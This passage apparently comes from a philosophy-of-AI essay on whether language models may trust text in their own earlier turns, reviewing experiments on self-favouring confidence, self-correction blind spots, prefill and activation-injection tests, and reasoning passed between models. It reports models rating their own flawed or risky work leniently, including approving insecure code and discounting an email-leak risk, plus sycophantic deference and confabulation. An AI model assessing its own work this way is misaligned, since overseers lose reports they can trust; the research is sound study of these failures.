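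Some evidence suggests that models depend on the kind of text they were trained with. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) describes a system in which software replaces a model's failed steps with a short summary of what went wrong. According to the paper, teaching the model to go back doesn't by itself teach it to continue after such a summary, so the training also includes artificial summaries. Von Recum and colleagues found that models are also sensitive to style. When another model reworded a model's reasoning while keeping the same content, it removed much of the hedging, and the share of sentences expressing doubt fell to about half its normal level. Accuracy fell more consistently than after any other change they tested, although nothing in the new wording was false.

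The results with planted errors suggest the opposite, since some models recover better from these errors than from their own mistakes. Training may have taught these models to check surprising lines, including lines they would never write. If so, their competence extends to some edits made by others, and the least safe lines may be mistakes that look normal to the model.

Rewarding final answers has another weakness as a source of entitlement. A model that writes "47 × 80 = 3750" and "47 × 6 = 292" will still reach the correct total, 4042, because the two errors cancel out, and it will earn the same reward as correct working would. With enough varied problems, such accidents should matter less. But as Levy and colleagues note, this kind of training requires only that the reasoning tokens help produce the answer. At most, it supports a general policy of using earlier lines in a certain way,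 and doesn't show that any particular line is true.

It is also debatable whether training provides the entitlement or only explains why the model is reliable. A network that had the same weights by chance would handle its earlier text just as well. A reliabilist would say both networks are equally entitled to rely on that text. Someone who thinks entitlement comes from a function acquired through past success would say only the trained network is. Graham's point that an ability can have a function and still often fail also applies here, so developers would have to measure how often relying on the earlier text leads to right answers.

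Even a reliable policy wouldn't give the inserted 292 all the support that a calculated 282 would have. No pass calculated the 292, so, as with a lucky guess, memory has no earlier warrant to preserve. A hearer with no reason for doubt might still be entitled to accept it.

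## The same answer shown as the model's own and as someone else's

An experimenter can show a model the line "47 × 6 = 292" by writing it into the model's reply, putting it in the user's message, or attributing it to another system. Several experiments have kept the words the same and changed only who appears to have written them. If a model relies on an answer more when it seems to be its own, memory might explain why, since the earlier work may still count as settled and the model need not reopen the question. But the model may also be showing the favouritism towards one's own opinions that Christensen argues against.

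### An answer the model can or cannot see

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models which of two latitudes belonged to a city, for example whether Ban Pa Sak lies at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. In a second round, the model saw the question again with advice supposedly from another language model, and could change its answer. The researchers made up the advice, which agreed with the model's answer, disagreed with it or was blank. They also told the model how often the adviser was right, from 50% of the time (no better than guessing) to 100%. In half the trials the model could see its own first answer, and in the other half "xx" replaced it. Researchers couldn't run this test on people, because people would remember their first answers.

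The table shows how often the final answer differed from the first one, averaged over the kinds of advice. The first three rows are for Gemma 3 12B, a small open model that gets about 76% of such questions right.

| Test | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Real cities | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Invented cities, with all the latitudes in the prompt | 33.2% | 17.2% |
| Real cities, first answer credited to another model | 31.3% | 33.2% |
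| Harder questions, OpenAI's o1-preview | 42.6% | 18.1% |

The effect was clearest when the advice was blank, because the model got no new information. In those trials, Gemma never changed a visible answer, and GPT-4o changed 0.7% of visible answers and 35.2% of hidden ones. Gemma wasn't simply copying the visible answer. In an easier test, where it had to say which of two numbers was even, the researchers replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time and its own correct answer only 8.8% of the time.

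In the third row, Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that the first answer came from another model of similar size, and Gemma no longer preferred the visible answer. They conclude that the model favours an answer only when the answer is its own. They have since published the study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

### Whether the visible answer is evidence

Keeping the first answer is reasonable when the model has no new information, because a second random draw is on average no more accurate than the first. This part of the result fits the memory answer.

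Gemma's confidence is harder to justify. Kumaran and colleagues measured it from the probabilities the model gave the two options, rescaled to match how often the model was right. When the advice was blank and the first answer hidden, confidence in the second round was almost exactly what it should have been. When the answer was visible, confidence was about 0.21 too high. On average it rose from roughly 0.75 to roughly 0.96, or from odds of 3 to 1 to 24 to 1. Agreement from an independent source that was right 89% of the time would justify a rise of that size. But the model's own first answer is not an independent source, so its confidence should have stayed at 0.75. The excess is a measure of the double counting described earlier.

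Kumaran and colleagues suggest that a visible answer stands in for the evidence that produced it. That would fit Ruth, who has forgotten the map and has only her card, better than it fits Gemma. Gemma still had the question and the same weights, and its confidence was accurate when the answer was hidden.

The probability that a model will write "b" could rise just because models tend to repeat themselves, rather than because the model is more confident in the answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) finds that token probabilities track the evidence for an answer, while the confidence a model states in words is closer to a sign that it is ready to commit. This supports interpreting the rise as increased confidence, but it doesn't rule out repetition.

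The other model's answer should have counted as some evidence, because a model of similar size probably does better than chance on these questions and wouldn't make all the same mistakes as Gemma. Yet Gemma gave that answer no extra weight, and gave a lot to its own, which added no new evidence. This looks like partiality, but the prompt said that the other model's accuracy was unknown. A fairer comparison would use a prompt saying that the other model was right 76% of the time, like Gemma itself.

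*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) counts a model's agreement with a user as evidence only if the model would have given the same answer without the user's suggestion. The same rule applies when a model agrees with itself. In the trials with blank advice, GPT-4o almost always confirmed a visible answer, but it would have changed about a third of those answers if it hadn't seen them. If a user asks "Are you sure?" and gets the same answer again, the repetition is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right.

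### Too much weight for disagreement

Kumaran and colleagues found that when Gemma's first answer was hidden, the model switched answers in 85% of the trials in which the adviser disagreed. A model that favoured its own opinions should instead resist contrary advice.

Suppose it is 75% confident, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time gives the other answer. Its confidence should fall to

(0.75 × 0.3) / (0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7) = 0.225 / 0.400 ≈ 0.56

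so it should keep its answer. But Gemma's confidence fell about 2.6 times as far as it should have, on average. A fall of that size would take it from 0.75 to about 0.27, and it would switch. With an adviser of this accuracy, Gemma was more likely than not to switch unless its initial confidence was above 0.96. Even when the adviser was right only half the time, and so told it nothing, Gemma usually switched if its initial confidence was below 0.77. Advice that agreed with Gemma moved its confidence by about the right amount. GPT-4o and a larger version of Gemma overreacted to disagreement in much the same way.

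Showing Gemma its own answer reduced its switching rate from 85% to 39%. The two errors then nearly cancelled out, leaving it slightly too confident instead of much too doubtful. Showing GPT-4o its own answer did little to reduce switching, which still happened in 84% of the trials.

None of the philosophical accounts fits this pattern well. Hume's hearer would ignore an adviser who is only guessing. Burge's hearer wouldn't accept the advice either, because she is already 75% confident in the opposite answer. Christensen's impartial reasoner would weigh her own answer and the adviser's by their accuracy alone. Gemma did switch more often when the adviser was more accurate, but it switched too often even when the adviser was only guessing. Kumaran and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings has taught models to defer, since people may reward answers that agree with them.

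### One error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) puts a wrong answer to a question, such as 1 + 1 = 3, either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply, which the model then continues. It doesn't ask the model to reconsider the answer. In one example, the model corrects the user at some length, but when the same words are in its own reply, it stops without correcting them.

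He measures the difference with what he calls the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in the model's reply) / (share corrected in the user's message)

If a model corrects 80 of 100 errors in the user's message but only 28 of the same errors in its own reply, its blind spot is 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The average for 14 open models that don't reason before answering was 64.5%, on errors from trivial questions, school maths and harder problems. The blind spots of two commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, were 52.5% and 41.4%.

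For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained on reasoning text, failed to reach the right answer to the trivial questions 9% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 54% when it was in its own reply. The difference was much smaller on the two harder sets.

The model can correct the same error when the user makes it, so the failure can't be due to missing knowledge. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, without further training. Qwen3-14B can answer with or without reasoning first. Without reasoning, it recovered from errors in its own reply 12% of the time. The rate was 87% when "Wait" followed the error and 84% with reasoning switched on.

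The memory answer can partly excuse these failures. A person doesn't recheck every line of her own working, and the lines a model writes itself may be right more often than the lines users ask it about. If so, it would make sense for the model to check its own lines less. But this doesn't excuse leaving 1 + 1 = 3 alone, because that line is plainly wrong whoever wrote it and takes almost no effort to recheck.

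But when Tsui moved errors that the models had made themselves into the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Most of the rest may be errors that the network can't recognise no matter where they appear, which fits the earlier finding that models recover more easily from planted mistakes than from their own.

### Going easy on one's own work

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, to rate computer code and other actions for correctness or risk. Each model rated the same work both when it was in the model's own earlier turn and the user then asked for a rating, and when it appeared in a user's message at the start of a new conversation. The models often rated the work as safer and more correct when it was in their own turn, and in one test they were five times as likely to approve code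 that contained a security flaw. In a simulation where an AI assistant could leak confidential emails, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation and 0 when the leak was its own.

The models were worse at telling good code from bad when they rated it in the same reply in which they had written it. In the new conversation, when one piece of code passed its tests and another failed, the passing one got the higher rating about 99 times in 100. In the same reply, the figure was about 89, because the ratings of bad code rose more than those of good code. A reasoner who gave all her own work a fixed bonus would be partial, but she could still tell her good work from her bad work. The earlier work can't count as settled here either, because the user has asked for it to be judged.

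Telling a model "you wrote this" in a user's message barely changed its ratings. The effect was also much weaker, and in some tests absent, when the work in the model's turn came from another model or a person. This might suggest that a model recognises its own work. If so, it most likely does so because its own text is unsurprising to it, as with the digits 292 in the earlier example. The model would then be just as lenient toward a person's text that happened to match exactly what it would have written.

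Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason didn't consistently reduce the effect. This seems to conflict with Tsui, who found that reasoning models have a small blind spot or none, and sometimes do better on errors in their own replies. But Tsui planted the errors, while Khullar and colleagues found the strongest effects with work that the model had really produced. So the good results of reasoning models on planted errors may be weak evidence of how they treat their own mistakes.

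### Opinions the model never held

An experimenter can also attribute to a model an opinion it never gave. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, asked eight models to rate 78 moral dilemmas on a scale from 1 to 7. They then chose a position the model had not preferred and told the model that it was either the model's own previous answer, the user's or another AI's. The table gives the share of trials in which three older models came to prefer the planted position to their original one.

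| Model | "Your" previous answer | The user's | Another AI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% |
| Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 100% | 100% | 61% |

The newer models were much less affected. The difference between the model's "own" answer and another AI's was 5 points for GPT-5.4 and 27 for Qwen-3.7-Max, the most affected of the five. Most of the effect came from the word "your". Qwen-3.7-Max adopted the planted position in 36% of trials when the prompt included "your" but not the introductory "Note that", and in 10% when it included neither.

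The models had no real memory of these answers, so they were in the position of Otto reading an entry that someone else had forged. But in this test a model could legitimately give a supposed earlier answer of its own more weight. A moral dilemma has no answer key, and the question is partly which option the model favours, so its own earlier answer is relevant in a way that a stranger's isn't. Christensen's principle concerns beliefs that can be true or false, so these results are weaker evidence of partiality than the results about latitudes.

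Wang and Koch also challenged the planted positions with an argument for the model's original view. Seven of the eight models kept the planted position in 26% to 47% of the trials in which they had adopted it, and Qwen-2.5 kept it in 86%. At this stage, it no longer mattered whether the position had been presented as the model's own or as someone else's.

On factual questions, a label of this kind can make a model more likely to abandon its current answer. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) gave seven models an argument for a wrong option just after the models had answered a multiple-choice question correctly. With no source given, the argument changed the answer 48.7% of the time on average. When the prompt added that the model had produced the argument in an earlier session, the figure rose to 55.7%. It rose for every model, for example from 23.4% to 30.4% for GPT-5.1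 and from 64.3% to 83.0% for Qwen3.5-4B. So models give extra weight to a view that the prompt describes as their own, even when it opposes the answer they have just given.

This may be less irrational than it looks. If a model really had answered B in one session and A in another, it would have no reason to favour the more recent answer, and its confidence should fall. The version without a source gives reasoning for B without indicating that anyone accepted it. Nikeghbal and colleagues also tried arguments written by other models, but didn't tell the model where they came from. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of presenting the reasoning as the model's own from the effect of telling it that some system had once reached the other answer. The note was also misleading, because the researchers had instructed the model to argue for the wrong option.

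### What current models still do

The effect of a bare label seems to be fading, at least for moral opinions. A label still moved GPT-5.1 by seven points on factual questions, in a test with its reasoning switched off. The leniency that Khullar and colleagues describe was present in GPT-5 and didn't reliably shrink with more reasoning, so it is the finding most likely to matter for current systems. The blind spot Tsui describes still appears in models that answer without reasoning, but it has largely disappeared from reasoning models when the errors are planted.

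The latitude experiments are the oldest of these, and their most advanced model was o1-preview, from 2024. Their finding that models give in too easily to disagreement is probably the less likely of the two to hold for newer models, because developers have since worked to make models less deferential. All the models in these experiments have newer successors, so the figures are better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens now.

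### An effect of training data

A simpler explanation involves no attitude to any source. Developers train chat models on examples of good conversations, in which the replies are usually polished. Tsui counted words such as "Wait" and "However" in several such collections. The typical example contained none, compared with 30 and 170 in two collections written by reasoning models. In the polished examples, the assistant often corrects a user but almost never corrects itself. A model trained on them would continue after "47 × 6 = 292" in its own reply as it would after any other line there, whether or not it treated the line as its own work.

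He tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples that included corrections. Its blind spot fell by 76% on maths tests, even though almost none of the examples were about maths. A few thousand examples about other subjects seem more likely to have taught the model that a reply may contain the word "Wait" than to have changed how much it trusts its own arithmetic.

Position in the conversation can't explain everything, though. When Kumaran and colleagues credited the first answer to another model, they describe changing only the user's second message, so the answer presumably stayed in the model's turn, yet the effect disappeared. Khullar and colleagues also kept the position fixed, and found less leniency towards other authors' work. A broader version of the explanation covers these cases. People who read "your previous answer" tend to stand by it, and a model trained on human writing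 may have learned to do the same. But this version is hard to test because it would predict almost any human-like bias.

Labels can also change how much a model relies on text even when there is no difference in what backs them up. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that nine models doing arithmetic accepted a wrong number more often when it was attributed to a tool than when it was attributed to the user. The user's number gained much of the same authority when the user described having worked it out. It is sensible to trust a calculator more than a person, but anyone who controls the text can write such a description. A later pass has only the text, so it can't look past a label to the speaker, as a person hearing testimony sometimes can.

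On the weaker reading of the question, the main issue is whether training produced a good policy, and it doesn't matter much whether that policy reflects an attitude or a habit of wording. A model with a good policy would keep an earlier answer when nothing has changed, without becoming more confident on seeing it. It would also correct an error in its own answer if it would correct the same error in a user's message.

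Tsui also found something that resembles Burge's mark of ownership. He compared a model's activations at the end of an error in its own reply with those at the end of the same error in the user's message. The average difference was similar across his three sets of problems, which suggests that it reflects whose turn the text is in, not what the text says. When he shifted the activations towards the pattern for the user's text, two small models corrected more of the errors in their own replies. But the pattern, like the turn markers, doesn't show who wrote the text. It seems to keep the model from questioning any text in its turn, including an answer, such as 292, that it never calculated.

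## A model asked whether it meant a word that was placed in its reply

Neither the turn markers nor the pattern Tsui found can reveal that a user wrote "292" into a model's reply. The model's earlier activations might, because they reflect how likely the model was to write that number. Several recent experiments test whether models use their activations this way when asked which words are their own.

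### An accident with "bread"

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested nine Claude models made by Anthropic, his employer. In each trial, he gave the model a sentence such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall" and asked it to say immediately what word it thought of. He then filled in the model's reply himself with a random word, such as "bread", and asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models typically answered that it was an accident. Anthropic summarised the first version of the paper in *Signs of introspection in large language models* (October 2025).

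They could have worked that out from the words alone, because bread has nothing to do with a crooked painting. So Lindsey changed the activations and left the words as they were. He recorded a model's activations as it was about to answer "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 100 other words to get a pattern that roughly represents bread. He then added this pattern to the activations at the sentence before the reply. The model then said more often that it had meant the word, and it made up reasons. In one example, Claude Opus 4.1 tried to explain why bread had come to mind, called its own explanation bizarre and backed away from it.

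Lindsey gives the rates in charts, based on 50 pairs of sentences and words for each setting. The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, the most capable models he tested, and only when he added the pattern slightly over halfway through the network's layers. He ran three controls:

- Adding the pattern for an unrelated word, to check that the match with the inserted word mattered.
- Adding the right pattern after the reply, at the question about whether the word was an accident. This had no similar effect.
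- Asking the model to copy out the sentence, to check that the pattern hadn't overwritten it.

Lindsey says that failures of introspection "remain the norm" in his experiments. He used very few wordings for each test, added patterns don't occur in normal use, and the patterns may carry meanings besides the intended word.

His comparison between models also needs care, because it uses the layer and strength that produced the largest effect in each model. Suppose a model disowns the inserted word 90% of the time at every layer and strength. Over 100 settings with 50 trials each, the lowest rate will probably be about 78% by chance. Small effects in the weaker models may therefore be due to chance. The result for Opus 4.1 is more convincing, since the effect appeared across a range of layers.

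Even in Opus 4.1, the added pattern may have changed what the sentence seemed to be about. After reading "Fresh bread was baking in the oven", one of Lindsey's sentences, a model could sensibly say that it had meant "bread". With the pattern added, the sentence about the painting may have had much the same effect. The model would then be accepting the word because it suited the sentence, without consulting any earlier intention.

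### The food the model had in mind

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, ran a related test on Llama-3.1-70B, an open model. When asked to "think of a food" and explain why it is interesting, the model tends to settle on one food before it writes anything. The researchers started its reply with "Haggis is" and asked it to report afterwards whether someone had written the beginning of its answer. In five subject areas, including food, sport and chemical elements, it gave a probability between 0.56 and 0.99 that someone had.

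They then replaced the cached activations for the user's question with those from a different question, "Describe haggis". The probability fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth. The swap also worked in reverse. When the model had freely chosen its topic and the researchers swapped in activations from a question about another topic, it wrongly reported a prefill for at least some timings of the swap in all eight areas they tried.

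The swap worked even when it was made after the model had finished its answer, just before it began to assess that answer. The model therefore seems to compare the reply with the earlier activations when it has to give a verdict, rather than label the text as its own while writing.

It is less clear that those activations hold an intention, because they also represent the user's question. Swapping them makes it seem that the user asked about haggis, and a reply about haggis fits that question whoever wrote it. But the user's actual question can't explain why the model flagged the inserted reply, since haggis is a good answer to "think of a food". To flag it, the model seems to have used what it would have said itself.

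Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, replicated another of Lindsey's tests in large open models. In that test, the experimenter adds a pattern to the model's activations and asks whether it notices an injected thought. In Lindsey's experiments, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 noticed and named the thought about 20% of the time, with no false alarms. Lederman and Mahowald found that the open models could detect that something was wrong but could not reliably identify what it was, and often guessed common, concrete words. Such a vague signal could help a model disown "bread", but it would not explain why Lindsey's effect required the matching word.

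### An intention that can be rebuilt

A language model could consult an earlier intention because its later passes can draw on the earlier activations, which the network can rebuild from the text if the software hasn't cached them. One reader of a LessWrong post about Lindsey's study, *Emergent introspective awareness in large language models*, had thought that a model generates each turn entirely separately, which would make this puzzling.

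Lindsey distinguishes between a model that works out afresh what it would have said and one that refers back to its earlier prediction. His controls favour the second explanation for Opus 4.1. But a model can refer back to an earlier position in the text without having kept anything from an earlier time.

When a word has been inserted into a model's reply, the model may not have had an intention for that position beforehand. It can read the whole conversation at once, including the sentence, "bread" and the question about it. As it does, it computes which word it would have produced in place of "bread", although nobody asked it to choose a word there. Similarly, if a friend wrote a letter in someone's name, she can say that she would never have written a remark in it, but she isn't remembering a decision to write something else.

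The check still uses more than the words, because it also draws on the network's activations. Another model or a person reading the same text would not have those activations. So the network has a kind of evidence about itself that other readers lack, even though the text and the weights fully determine that evidence.

### Spotting altered text

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested how well models recognise text they didn't write, without altering their activations. They first found harmless preferences that a model expressed consistently, such as indie games over blockbuster games. They then inserted text favouring the other option into the model's reasoning, its answer or an earlier turn, and asked the model whether it had written everything itself.

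Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the alterations, depending on where they were, and never rejected text that was its own. It was most accurate on altered reasoning, averaging about 68% across altered and genuine texts, compared with 50% for guessing. If half the texts are altered, its answer "not mine" is almost conclusive, but "mine" is weak evidence. Out of 100 altered and 100 genuine texts, it would claim 65 of the altered ones and all of the genuine ones, so only 61% of the texts it claimed would be its own.

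Giving the model more explanation and room to reason raised its detection rate. In the most favourable version, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the altered reasoning. But warning models in advance also made them disown more of their own text.

In most cases, the models seem to rely on how the text reads. Rewording the reasoning with a different model made the Claude models much more likely to call it foreign, and imitating their own style made them less likely to do so. The researchers' software had also accidentally left hidden tags in GPT-5.2's messages, and Opus 4.5 cited these tags as a sign that it hadn't written the messages.

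Some models were also more likely to say they had written successful work than failed work. GPT-5.2 did this when shown attempts to fix real software bugs, while Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing almost all the attempts it was shown, including most of its own successful ones. But Opus 4.6 was the best of 14 models at telling replaced replies from originals in ordinary conversations where the researchers had replaced one reply. When models were only asked to continue such conversations, they almost never mentioned the replacement.

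Open reasoning models did worse. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested four of them on science and maths questions, altering the reasoning in half the cases. The models' accuracy was usually just above 50%, even when the second half of the reasoning had been deleted, and without a warning they did no better than chance. They were about as good at spotting changes in another model's reasoning as in their own, so they seem to have been noticing oddities rather than recognising their own reasoning. When told that one irrelevant sentence had been inserted, the models located it between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time, but they located a reworded or deleted sentence only a few per cent of the time.

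*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested whether six open models could tell their own words from the user's. The models saw pairs of words in which either the user supplied the second word or the model had to think of one. When asked straight away, the models always recognised the words they had thought of. When asked after a whole block of pairs, with no feedback on their answers, they correctly attributed 76% of the user's words to the user, but they also attributed 62% of their own words to the user. A person might make this mistake because her memory had faded, but the models still had the whole conversation in their context, so a complete record of who said what was evidently not enough for them to identify the source reliably.

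A model may also invent a source for a belief that was placed in it. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026), researchers altered a model so that it believed the user had asked about a different topic. When they warned the model, it often noticed the conflict between the two topics. But it concluded that the user had changed their mind, not that someone had altered it.

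### Memories of someone else's past

Sydney Shoemaker introduced quasi-memory, the memory-like state that Burge argues against, in 1970 to defend John Locke's idea that you are the same person as someone in the past if you can remember that person's experiences. Critics had objected that this is circular, because you can only remember experiences that were yours. Derek Parfit later defined quasi-memory by three conditions, roughly that you seem to remember an experience, that someone had it, and that your seeming memory depends on it in the right kind of way. Ordinary memory is then quasi-memory of your own past. In Parfit's example, a surgeon copies some of Paul's memories of Venice into Jane's brain. Jane has never been to Venice, so she doesn't remember it, but she quasi-remembers it.

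Llama with its activations swapped is a little like Jane. The activations came from a real run of the network, which was about to describe haggis, and they affected what the model took to be its own in a different run. Opus 4.1 with the added pattern isn't like Jane, because no run had ever been about to say "bread" in reply to that sentence, so its claim to have meant the word is closer to a false memory.

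Burge thinks Shoemaker and Parfit assume what they set out to explain when they base an account of persons on quasi-memory. Jane can ask whose memory of Venice she has only if she can keep the question in mind as her own while she answers it. If she kept it in mind only through quasi-memory, she would first have to find out whose question it was, which would take more thinking and more memory. So a creature needs ordinary memory before it can have quasi-memory.

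A defender can reply that Jane doesn't have to find out, because she can treat every quasi-memory as her own unless she has a reason not to. That default is reasonable in a world where surgeons rarely copy memories. Burge could accept this and say that a state she treats as her own without inquiry already plays the role of ordinary memory, so the reply concedes his point. The reply still helps to separate two questions, whether a reasoner may treat a step as her own by default and whether the step really is hers.

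The default is riskier for a language model. Copying memories between people, as in Jane's surgery, is science fiction, but developers, users and researchers routinely do the equivalent to models by putting text into their replies.

### A patient whose memories did not feel like his

People, too, may remember something without feeling that the memory is their own. In 2012 Stanley Klein and Shaun Nichols described R.B., who had injured his head in a road accident. For a time afterwards, he could recall scenes from his earlier life in detail but felt no ownership of them. He compared a memory of a childhood day at the beach to a photograph of someone else's holiday. The feeling later returned. Klein and Nichols concluded that the feeling of ownership is an addition to memory and can be missing while the rest remains.

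The philosopher Rebecca Roache finds their description of his experience implausible, and she denies that the case troubles memory-based theories of personal identity in the way they suggest. R.B.'s own words give some reason to be cautious, because he described the beach scene as one with himself in it, so he still took the child to be him. He reported losing a feeling, and it is hard to tell from one man's account whether the memory itself had changed. He also had other ways of knowing that the past was his, such as what his family told him.

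If Klein and Nichols are right, the models in Ranjan and colleagues' experiment resemble R.B. in one way, because they kept the words but lost track of which were theirs. The opposite happened in the bread experiment, when the model claimed as its own a word that had been placed in its reply. But R.B. was not mistaken about whose life he was remembering, while the models were mistaken about whose words they were reading.

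### Remembered or inferred

Even a perfect check of the earlier activations could not always show whether the model or the user wrote a word. Suppose a user inserts "292" in 100 conversations and lets the model, which gives 292 a probability of 0.30 as before, choose the number in another 100. The program will draw 292 in about 30 of the second group. The text and the earlier activations are the same in all of the roughly 130 conversations that now contain "47 × 6 = 292", so nothing available to a later pass can distinguish those in which the model wrote 292 from those in which the user inserted it.

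A person would normally remember whether she had said "292" herself or a friend had said it for her. The model's activations can indicate only that it might well have written 292, because the number is sampled outside the network and the sampling leaves no trace except the number. So when a model correctly says that a line is its own, it is inferring this from what it would have written, the style of the text and whose turn the text is in.

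Consistent with this, *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that the assistant claims to have written a character's text more often when the activations for that character are closer to those for the model's usual assistant character. The correlation between claim rate and distance is −0.88. This resemblance can be good evidence that the assistant wrote the text, but it isn't a memory of writing it.

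People sometimes rely on inference too. A woman who reads an unsigned note in an old book may decide that she wrote it because she would have phrased it that way. She may be right, but like Ruth with the card, she is inferring this rather than remembering it.

A model could also distinguish its own text without knowing that it wrote it. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that large chat models continue their own text more confidently than text by other models, even without markers showing whose turn it is. This seems to be partly due to an internal signal of how surprising each new token is. The signal operates all the time, whereas the verdict about haggis came only when the model was asked. In that respect the signal is closer to the mark of ownership that Burge thinks reasoning requires. But because it tracks surprise, it would react more to "567" than to "292", and it would not distinguish an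 unsurprising forgery from the model's own text.

If a model can only infer that it wrote "47 × 6 = 282", that inference can't be what first justifies a later pass in using the line, because the inference would itself need justification and would rely on earlier text. On the weaker reading, the model doesn't need to know who wrote the line. It can use the line if lines it would readily have written tend to be right, and this holds equally when a user wrote it.

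## Reasoning text handed to another model or to a later session

A model given another model's reasoning text might never have written that text itself. If reasoning text works as testimony, any competent reader who accepts it should be able to continue from it, but if it works as private memory, it may help only the model that wrote it, like a shopping list in one person's shorthand. Researchers have tested this by giving one model's unfinished reasoning to another.

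### Finishing another model's solution

In *Reasoning Relay*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-70B solve 5,000 competition maths problems, cut each solution off at three points, and had a smaller model from each family finish it. A cut at "50%" means that half of the solution's total surprisal, measured by the model that wrote it, came before the cut. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

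| Author | Finisher | Finisher alone | Cut at 25% | Cut at 50% | Cut at 75% | Author alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4B | Gemma-1B | 36.3 | 41.8 | 49.9 | 55.3 | 68.1 |
| Gemma-4B | Llama-8B | 47.8 | 43.6 | 53.2 | 63.8 | 68.1 |
| Llama-70B | Gemma-1B | 36.3 | 36.2 | 38.5 | 42.0 | 60.8 |
| Llama-70B | Llama-8B | 47.8 | 42.2 | 46.3 | 50.1 | 60.8 |

The figures from Lu and colleagues support a weaker claim than their conclusion that models continue text from their own family better. Llama-8B finished Gemma's solutions more accurately than the smaller Gemma-1B did at every cut, because it is the better solver. A fairer comparison is how the gap between these two models changes with the family that wrote the text. At the first two cuts, Gemma-1B was about 2 to 3 points behind Llama-8B on Gemma's text and 6 to 8 points behind on Llama's, so family made a difference of roughly 4 points.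 Family made no difference at the last cut.

A short opening could also lower accuracy. Llama-8B solved 47.8% of the problems alone, but only 42.2% when it started from the first quarter of the reasoning text written by a larger model in the same family. Lu and colleagues never had a model continue its own truncated text, so their results can't separate the effect of switching models from the effect of the interruption.

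### Taking the answer or following the working

A model that is given another model's reasoning and answers correctly may have followed the reasoning, or may just have found the answer in it. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, gave reasoning by three stronger models to four weaker ones, one tenth at a time. On AIME, an American maths competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, the weaker models solved between 16% and 46% of the problems alone. With the complete text, they came within 0.2 percentage points of the stronger models' accuracy on average.

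When the readers had to answer at once, 94.5% of their first correct answers on AIME came at or after the point where the text stated the right answer. These readers were in the position of Barnett's police chief, who has only the detective's conclusion. When readers could continue the reasoning before answering, 88% of first correct answers came before that point.

The reader could have solved some of those problems anyway. Cheng and colleagues therefore also examined 494 partial texts that didn't yet contain the answer but helped a reader solve a problem it had failed alone. About half offered an approach, such as a way to split the problem into cases, and about half offered concrete progress, such as an equation.

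*Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (Li and Goyal, 2025) found much less benefit. Ten models were each given the opening part of a stronger model's reasoning on maths problems that the receiving model had solved at most once in eight attempts. On the problems that were this hard for all ten, no model's success rate exceeded 9.2%. On each model's own set of hard problems, success rates ranged from about 20% to 35%. The two studies are compatible, because Li and Goyal kept only problems beyond the receiving model's ability and never gave it the whole solution, and a model may understand partial reasoning without being able to continue it.

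Li and Goyal also found that text from a reader model's own teacher helped it no more than text from other strong models. Qwen3-1.7B, for example, had been trained partly on solutions by Qwen3-235B. If models shared a private language with their students, the teacher's text should have helped more.

Reasoning text in plain English may leave out what a weaker model needs. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) had small models finish solutions begun by 12 open reasoning models. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the 12, ranked 11th for how much its text helped the small models. But Kimi-K2-Thinking, which tied for third in accuracy, ranked first, and the overall correlation between a model's accuracy and the usefulness of its text was weak (−0.39).

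### Borrowed mistakes

A model that reads another model's reasoning can also adopt its errors. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, tested questions whose answer is a clinical value, such as a risk score, based on a patient's notes. They had another model delete any stated answer from the reasoning, then gave the same text to five reasoning models. Agreement among the models rose from 25% to as much as 66%, and they often agreed on a wrong answer. Reasoning written by the weakest model cut the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B from 43% to 24%.

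On Hume's view, a hearer should have discounted such a poor source. But Pal and colleagues put the borrowed text where the model's own reasoning normally goes, with no label showing that it came from elsewhere. GPT-OSS-20B could therefore judge the text only by the quality of its reasoning, which it did poorly.

Some of the information in reasoning text may be specific to the model that wrote it. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a judge model tried to predict other models' answers. Seeing Llama's reasoning improved the judge's predictions of Llama's answers by 24.0 points and of other models' answers by 18.2 points on average. The difference is only weak evidence for this, because reasoning that heads towards an answer reveals more about the answer of the model that wrote it than about other models' answers.

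### Records from the wrong maze

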